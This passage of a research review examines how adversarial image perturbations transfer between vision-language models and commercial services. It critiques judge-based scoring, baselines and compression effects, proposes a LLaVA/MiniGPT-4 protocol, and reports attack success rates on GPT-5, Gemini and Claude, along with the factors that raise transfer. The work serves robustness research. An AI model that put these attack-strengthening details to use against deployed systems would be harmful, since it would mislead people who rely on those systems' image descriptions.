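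Other results count against a simple version of the hypothesis. MF-it made LLaVA produce the goal description only 27.6% of the time, even though the encoders probably matched, so false descriptions also depend on which of the encoder's vectors the VLM uses. Guan and colleagues' images seemed to increase toxic language across VLMs with different encoders. This would be a counterexample if tests with random noise ruled out other causes.

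The attacks in this comparison also differ in both aim and method. Schaeffer and colleagues used gradients through the whole VLM, while most of the successful attacks on descriptions used only an encoder. An end-to-end attack may exploit peculiarities of one projector or language model, whatever its aim. The end-to-end attack from BLIP-2 had little effect on LLaVA-1.5, but this doesn't establish that the method was the cause, because VT-Attack, which used only an encoder, did no better from CLIP ViT-B/16 or SigLIP.

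A direct test would use the same end-to-end attack to make two sets of images, one meant to produce a false description of the picture and the other a fixed, harmless sentence unrelated to it. If the hypothesis is right, the false descriptions should transfer better even when both attacks succeed equally often on the source model.

### Why similarity scores mislead

Many studies also score captions with CLIP, which is partly circular if the attacker used CLIP to make the images. The attack changes the image's CLIP features, the VLM describes the changed features, and CLIP then measures how much the description has changed. An error that CLIP is insensitive to, such as a wrong number of objects, would have little effect on either the attack or the score.

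The results for GDA on LLaVA-1.5 are consistent with a bias from scoring captions with the source encoder. The caption's match with the picture fell by 0.0261 when scored by CLIP ViT-L/14, the source encoder, and by 0.0139 when scored by CLIP RN-50. Some of this difference arises because ViT-L/14's scores vary more in general. The ViT-L/14 score fell 1.9 times as much as the RN-50 score for GDA on LLaVA-1.5, but it also fell 1.4 times as much for the end-to-end attack on BLIP-2, which didn't use ViT-L/14. The circularity is only partial, because the VLM has to put the change into words and the caption is scored against the original picture.

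Similarity scores also need an unattacked baseline for each VLM, because models write in different styles. The next table uses the SGHA-Attack study's score, which uses CLIP text encoders to compare the VLM's answer with the goal caption.

| Attack and target | Unattacked | Attacked | Rise | Goal description given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS on BLIP-2 | 0.448 | 0.633 | 0.185 | 34.8% |
| SGHA-Attack on MiniGPT-4 | 0.315 | 0.637 | 0.322 | 95.6% |

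The scores under attack are almost the same, although one attack succeeded nearly three times as often as the other. The increase over the baseline reflects this difference much better.

### Image files, prompts and random answers

Saving an altered image as an 8-bit file changes each pixel value by at most 0.5/255, which is small compared with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Lossy compression is more damaging. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested SGHA-Attack separately after rounding the images to 16 levels and after JPEG compression at quality 75.

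| Target | No processing | 16 levels | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 89.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% |
| LLaVA | 96.4% | 76.4% | 38.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 95.6% | 73.4% | 24.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4% | 44.4% | 15.8% |

Rounding to 16 levels can change a pixel value by up to 8.5/255, more than the attack can, but most of the attacks on the first three models still worked. JPEG compression reduced attack success much more. MiniGPT-4 looks easier to attack than UniDiffuser without compression but far harder with it, so reported transfer rates should specify the file format.

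Resizing affects transfer because VLMs take images of different sizes. LLaVA-1.5's encoder takes 336 by 336 pixels and MiniGPT-4's takes 224 by 224. Shrinking an image from the larger size to the smaller by averaging neighbouring pixels typically reduces independent pixel changes of plus or minus 8/255 to about 4.4/255. Smoother patterns lose less. Cropping can also cut off part of the pattern, and padding an image to make it square shrinks the picture inside the frame. An attack can therefore transfer worse in one direction than in the other because of image size alone.

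The wording of the question affects how much an answer can get wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked for a one-sentence description, while Wang, Luo and colleagues allowed a longer answer. A longer answer can mention both the attack's target content and the image's actual content, so a judge may count it as either a successful attack or a correct description.

VLMs can also give different answers to the same question about the same image, because they usually choose each word at random according to its probability. If a VLM describes each unattacked image wrongly 10% of the time, and a researcher counts an image as misled when any of five independent answers is wrong, about 41% of unattacked images will count as misled. Always taking the most probable word largely removes this randomness. A researcher who wants to keep the randomness should average over several answers and do the same for unattacked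 images.

### How far to trust the judge

A model judge makes it practical to score thousands of free-text answers, but its errors directly affect the measured transfer rate. Zhang and colleagues showed the judge the unperturbed picture so that the attack couldn't mislead the judge too. They also compared four judge models on 100 examples. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 98, two versions of Gemini agreed on 84, and all four models agreed on 82.

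If two judges disagree on 16% of the examples, the success rates they report can differ by up to 16 percentage points. Judges that agree can still be wrong, because different models can make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not measure the judges' accuracy against human annotators at scale.

Human ratings make it possible to correct the rate. Let h be the share of truly wrong descriptions that the judge rejects, and f the share of correct descriptions that it also rejects. Then

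true rate = (judged rate − f) / (h − f)

If h is 95% and f is 15%, a judged rate of 55% corresponds to a true rate of 50%, and a judged rate of 16% corresponds to a true rate of about 1%. An over-strict judge could therefore account for almost all of a 16% baseline on unaltered images.

### Repeated and evenly spaced results

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, report results for LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, Flamingo and BLIP-2. In their COCO results, the rows for three of the four VLMs differ by fixed amounts, though no two rows are identical. The table shows the differences between their new attack and two comparison attacks, TA-UAP and TC-UAP. The four values in each cell are for classification, captioning, general questions and specific questions.

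| Target | New attack minus TA-UAP | TA-UAP minus TC-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.050, 0.050, 0.050, 0.050 | 0.030, 0.030, 0.030, 0.030 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.050, 0.050, 0.050, 0.050 | 0.030, 0.030, 0.030, 0.030 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.050, 0.050, 0.050, 0.050 | 0.030, 0.030, 0.030, 0.030 |
| Flamingo | 0.048, 0.072, 0.061, 0.073 | 0.037, 0.017, 0.012, 0.013 |

Separate measurements don't normally produce this pattern. Even if one attack were better by the same amount on every task, random variation between images would make the measured differences vary, as they do for Flamingo. The cause is unclear and could be an error in preparing the table. Until the individual answers can be checked, the results for these three models shouldn't count as evidence.

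Success rates for Fang and colleagues' attack would not be transfer rates, because the attack queries the target model while optimising the image and also alters the vectors that represent the user's text. Fang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the model's output probabilities, but their loss is the probability of the goal text.

In the GDA study's results with CLIP ViT-B/16 as the source, the rows for VT-Attack and an attack by Cui and colleagues match to the fourth decimal place in all seven columns. One row is probably a copy of the other. This makes the comparison between attacks from that encoder unreliable, but it doesn't affect GDA's own result.

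### A protocol for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4

A study of transfer between LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 should test both directions under the same conditions. LLaVA-1.5-7B and the version of MiniGPT-4 with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna are a suitable pair, and the study should record the exact model files. Adding LLaVA-1.5-13B and InstructBLIP as targets would help separate the causes of transfer. LLaVA-1.5-13B has the same encoder as LLaVA-1.5-7B but a different projector and language model, and InstructBLIP has the same encoder as MiniGPT-4.

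The researcher needs about 1,200 photographs that both main models describe correctly before any attack. The researcher uses 200 to choose the attack's settings and the other 1,000 for the test, which gives a 95% margin of error of at most 3.1 percentage points on a single rate. Each test photograph gets a randomly chosen goal caption before the attacks begin.

On each source model, the researcher runs an encoder-based attack and an end-to-end attack at perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255, continuing each until its success rate on that model levels off. The researcher runs both attacks once to cause any wrong description and once to produce the goal caption. To test the hypothesis about forced replies, the researcher also uses the end-to-end attack to produce one fixed, harmless sentence.

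All photographs start as 336 by 336 pixel files. When MiniGPT-4 is the source, the attack computes gradients through the step that shrinks the image to 224 pixels, so both transfer directions produce files of the same size. The researcher saves each altered image in a lossless 8-bit format, reloads it, checks that no pixel value has changed by more than the budget, and runs each VLM on the file with its usual preprocessing. A second test uses JPEG copies at quality 75.

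Each VLM answers the same short request for a description, always choosing the most probable word. On 200 of the test photographs, the researcher repeats the test with two other wordings and with five random answers per image, and reports the averages. Every setting needs the following controls:

- the original photograph, saved and resized in the same way;
- the photograph with random noise at the full budget;
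- the photograph with a perturbation computed for a different photograph;
- a white-box attack on the target, with the same budget and aim;
- for goal captions, a check of each answer against another photograph's goal.

The judge model receives the original photograph and the answer, in random order and with no indication of which condition produced the answer. For targeted attacks, it compares the answer with the goal caption instead. Three people rate a random sample of 600 untargeted answers under the same conditions, with 100 from each main model for unaltered images, random noise and transferred attacks. Their majority verdicts determine h and f for the correction, calculated separately for attacked and unattacked images in case the judge performs differently on them. Targeted answers need a similar sample because judging whether a text matches a goal is a different task.

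The report should give results for each transfer direction separately, with the numbers of successes and photographs, the rate for every control, and both the judged and corrected rates. The main result is how much the success rate exceeds the rate for a perturbation made for a different photograph, with a margin of error from resampling the photographs.

The additional targets make the result easier to interpret. If images made on MiniGPT-4's encoder mislead InstructBLIP but not LLaVA, and images made on LLaVA's encoder mislead the larger LLaVA but not MiniGPT-4, the shared encoder is the best explanation for transfer. If the images also transfer between LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 at well above the control rates, the two encoders must share weaknesses despite having different weights.

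## Tests on deployed commercial systems

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its architecture, weights and training data secret. They may also resize or filter an image before the model receives it, and can replace the model without changing its name. A test on such a service therefore can't establish why an attack transferred or failed. It also can't give a normalised transfer rate, because calculating one requires the success rate of a white-box attack on the target. Researchers can download LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, so they can check which encoder each model has and attack it directly to measure that rate.

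Tests on deployed commercial systems are valuable because their targets were not built for the experiment. Laboratory studies often pair models that share ImageNet training or an encoder, which may make attacks transfer unusually well. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism* (2017) cites early commercial tests in which Papernot and colleagues misled classifiers hosted by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, and Liu and colleagues misled Clarifai's.

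### Four image-recognition services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, ran the largest of the early tests, on Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud. They trained their own source models and varied five things:

- the architecture (ResNet, VGG-16 or Inception-v3);
- the depth of the ResNets (18, 34 or 50 layers);
- whether the ResNets had been pretrained on ImageNet;
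- the training images (ordinary, augmented or adversarial);
- the attack, with nine to choose from.

One study used 180 combinations of attack settings to alter the same 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes, producing 36,000 images. A second experiment of the same size tested gender classification on three of the services, leaving out Google's because it did not offer that feature.

Scoring the answers was difficult because each service returns several labels, each with a confidence score. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS gave "sports" 91.7%, "sphere" 86.7% and "baseball" 78.9%. Mao and colleagues therefore made a list by hand of the labels they would accept for each class. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for Google and AWS, and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu. They counted an altered image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained, and as matched if the service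 returned a label that fit the source model's wrong answer.

The table shows results for object recognition. The averages cover all attacks made on ResNets. The one-step figures are estimates from the study's regression, which assumes that an attack adds the same number of points on every service.

| Service | Misclassified, average | Misclassified, one-step attack | Misclassified, random pattern | Matched, average |
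|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | about 30% | 39.1% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | about 26% | 36.7% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 7.1% | about 14% | 16.5% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | about 14% | 25.4% | 9.7% |

For the random patterns, Mao and colleagues moved every pixel value up or down at random by the full budget. They drew up to 1,000 patterns per image, stopping when one misled the source model. These patterns use no gradient, yet they caused more errors on all four services than the one-step attack was estimated to cause.

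Mao and colleagues conclude that the overall length of a perturbation matters more than the largest change to any pixel. Across their adversarial examples, length had a correlation of more than 0.8 with misclassification, compared with at most 0.41 for the largest change. Results from the random patterns, the study's closest equivalent to a noise baseline, suggest that much of the untargeted transfer came from damage to the images. Perturbations could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range (25.5/255), and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the noise was visible.

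Mao and colleagues divide by all the altered images they sent, including any whose originals the service already got wrong, which may inflate the rates further. They found higher rates for photographs that the source model had misclassified before any change, and they recommend such photographs for testing a service. But a service is probably more likely to misclassify these photographs even when they are unaltered.

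### Which laboratory conclusions held

Mao and colleagues' results supported one of the six laboratory conclusions they checked, that simple one-step attacks transfer better than many-step versions. The open-model benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues shows the same pattern. With ResNet-50 as the source, the one-step attack misled VGG-16 on 54.6% of images and the plain many-step version on 36.5%. But with momentum added, the many-step attack reached 57.9%, and it also overtook the one-step attack on the other six undefended targets. Mao and colleagues didn't include momentum, so their advice to test a service with the one-step attack first applies only to the older methods they compared.

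Three conclusions failed on the services:

- VGG networks were not the best sources. No architecture led consistently.
- Simpler sources were not generally better. For object recognition, the depth of a ResNet made almost no difference. VGG-16 beat VGG-11 by 7.8 points, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 were within 0.1 points of VGG-11.
- A larger gap between the source's raw scores for its wrong label and the runner-up did not reliably help. The gap between the corresponding probabilities predicted transfer better.

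The result on simplicity is a weaker contradiction than it appears, because Demontis and colleagues measured complexity by how a model fits its data, whereas Mao and colleagues counted layers. Depth alone would also be an odd reason for 16 layers to do so much better than both 13 and 19. The result is at least as likely to come from something specific to the VGG-16 model they used.

The other two conclusions held in part. A larger limit on each pixel helped mainly because it allowed a longer perturbation. Targeted attacks, which almost never transferred in Liu and colleagues' tests, had matching rates of 3% to 10%, significantly above zero. These rates don't contradict the earlier result, because Liu and colleagues required the goal label to come first, while here any label above the threshold counted. A service may also return a matching label for the unaltered photograph, especially a broad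 one such as "sports", so the rates shouldn't be compared with zero.

Pretraining the source model lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8 points and raised the matching rate by 2.0. Mao and colleagues infer that similarity between source and target is hard to define, since a more similar source should raise both rates. The two results are easier to reconcile if misclassification at this perturbation budget mostly reflects damage to the image and matching depends more on features the models share.

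Mao and colleagues found that robust training of the source model changed either rate by only about one point. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reported a much larger gain from light robust training in its tests on Alibaba Cloud, but Mao and colleagues tried only one form of robust training and may have missed the largest gain.

The choice of target service alone accounted for 64.5% of the variation in misclassification rates. The service, the attack and the source model's training together accounted for about 90%. But Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services, because their thresholds and lists of acceptable labels differ.

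### Changed descriptions from commercial VLMs

Early tests on commercial chatbots also found that attack success rates varied widely between systems. In a 2023 study by Dong and colleagues, they ranged from 22% on Google's Bard to 86% on Baidu's ERNIE, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026).

In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Their own attack, MPCAttack, combines CLIP-type encoders with a vision-language model's encoder and an encoder trained without text. GPT-4o-mini compared each tested model's answer with that model's description of the target image for targeted attacks, or of the original image for untargeted attacks. The last column gives the untargeted rate for Chain of Attack (CoA), the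 weakest method in the comparison.

| Target | MPCAttack, targeted | MPCAttack, untargeted | CoA, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 99.2% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78.9% | 97.6% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 98.7% | 7.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8.2% | 66.7% | 36.1% |

CoA almost never produced the goal description on any of the four systems, yet by the untargeted measure it succeeded on Claude 3.5 for more than a third of images. This may be because Claude's descriptions vary more from one answer to the next, or because they mention the distortion. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) includes examples where descriptions from commercial VLMs mention a painterly texture or a swirling filter in the altered image. This makes the description less like the original, even if the model identifies the scene correctly.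 The untargeted rate for Claude is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from unaltered images, and the targeted rates are more reliable evidence.

The most recent test, in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), covered GPT-5 and two 2026 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used 100 pairs of original and goal pictures and a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack succeeded if a judge scored the target's descriptions of the altered picture and the goal picture as at least 0.3 similar, on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's attack, VISTA, uses a VLM's answers about partly covered pictures to decide where to concentrate the perturbation. The VISTA-Proxy version queries an open VLM, so it sends nothing to the commercial target before the final test.

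| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average of five open VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 2% | 1% | 0% | 2.4% |
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% | 54.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% | 57.8% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 81% | 64% | 69.4% |

AdvDiffVLM's near-zero rates show that the criterion seldom counts an ineffective attack as a success, so chance can't explain the high rates. With 100 pairs, the 95% interval for VISTA-Proxy on Claude is 54.2% to 72.7%, well above FOA-Attack's 13.3% to 28.9%. The differences among the three strongest attacks on GPT-5 and Gemini are too small to interpret.

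Three people also rated VISTA-Proxy's 300 results, and the success rates based on their majority verdicts were within two percentage points of the judge's. But a success often means only that the answer roughly resembles the goal. GPT-5's answers contained at least one of three goal keywords for 88% of images and all three for 19%. For the version of VISTA that queries the target while preparing the attack, raising the required similarity from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the success rate from 97% to 45% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 11% on Claude.

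The term "zero queries" also needs qualification, because Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy chose one of VISTA's main settings by comparing seven options on these same three commercial models. Success on GPT-5 ranged from about 57% to 97% depending on the option. An attacker with no access to the target would have to choose without that information.

### Agreement with the open-model evidence

Smaller perturbation budgets sharply reduced transfer, as they do between open classifiers. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-5 dropped from 96% at 16/255 to 63% at 8/255 and 18% at 4/255. No attack exceeded 5% on Claude at 8/255. Rewording the request for a description changed VISTA-Proxy's success rates by at most three percentage points, which fits CroPA's finding that changing the prompt reduces an attack's success less than changing the model does.

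Using several source models also helped, as it did in Liu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet classifiers. The three strongest attacks all used several encoders. AttackVLM, which used one CLIP-type encoder at a time in these tests, had a success rate of at most 4% on the commercial models when it did not query them.

Surprisingly, VISTA-Proxy misled GPT-5 more often (93%) than LLaVA-1.5 (81%, the attack's best result on an open VLM). Its source models include the 336-pixel CLIP that LLaVA-1.5 uses. A shared encoder could explain the LLaVA-1.5 result, but nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it also explains the GPT-5 result. The metric may also contribute to the gap. If a weaker VLM describes the goal picture badly, its description of a successfully altered picture may not match, and the attack then counts as a failure.

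Two studies can disagree widely even when they name the same attack and the same target. The following rates are for targeted M-Attack.

| Target | Li, Xu and colleagues | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 96% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9% | 69% |
| InternVL3-8B | 68.1% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 53% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 31.0% | 59% |

Different pictures, source encoders or judging could account for the whole gap in the GPT-5 row, even if OpenAI did not change the model between the tests. The rates for Qwen and GLM, whose weights anyone can download, differ by about as much.

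All of these attacks were designed to produce false descriptions. Their success is no evidence that image jailbreaks transfer to the same systems, because the open-model experiments showed that the two kinds of attack can behave very differently.

### After the model has been replaced

A test on a commercial system measures an attack's success rate against one version of the service on particular dates. Once the company replaces that version, the rate no longer describes the service people use. The test still shows that someone without access to the model's weights could mislead a working product despite any preprocessing and filters. Comparisons between attacks on that version also remain valid if the researchers ran them at about the same time.

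A high success rate shows that a model had a weakness, but a low one leaves open whether an untried attack would succeed. In the study by Li, Xu and colleagues, no targeted attack succeeded more than 8.2% of the time on Claude 3.5. M-Attack and FOA-Attack also did poorly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but VISTA-Proxy then reached 64% on that model. Whether VISTA-Proxy would have worked on Claude 3.5 is unknown.

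If researchers save the altered images and the answers, and record the exact model version, their test will be more useful once the model is replaced. Others can then send the same images to the replacement. If fewer images succeed, the new model is more resistant to those images, though new attacks may still work. Including an open vision-language model with fixed weights in both tests helps separate changes in the service from changes in the scoring. If the attack success rate on the open model also shifts for the same images, the scoring or the test conditions must have changed.
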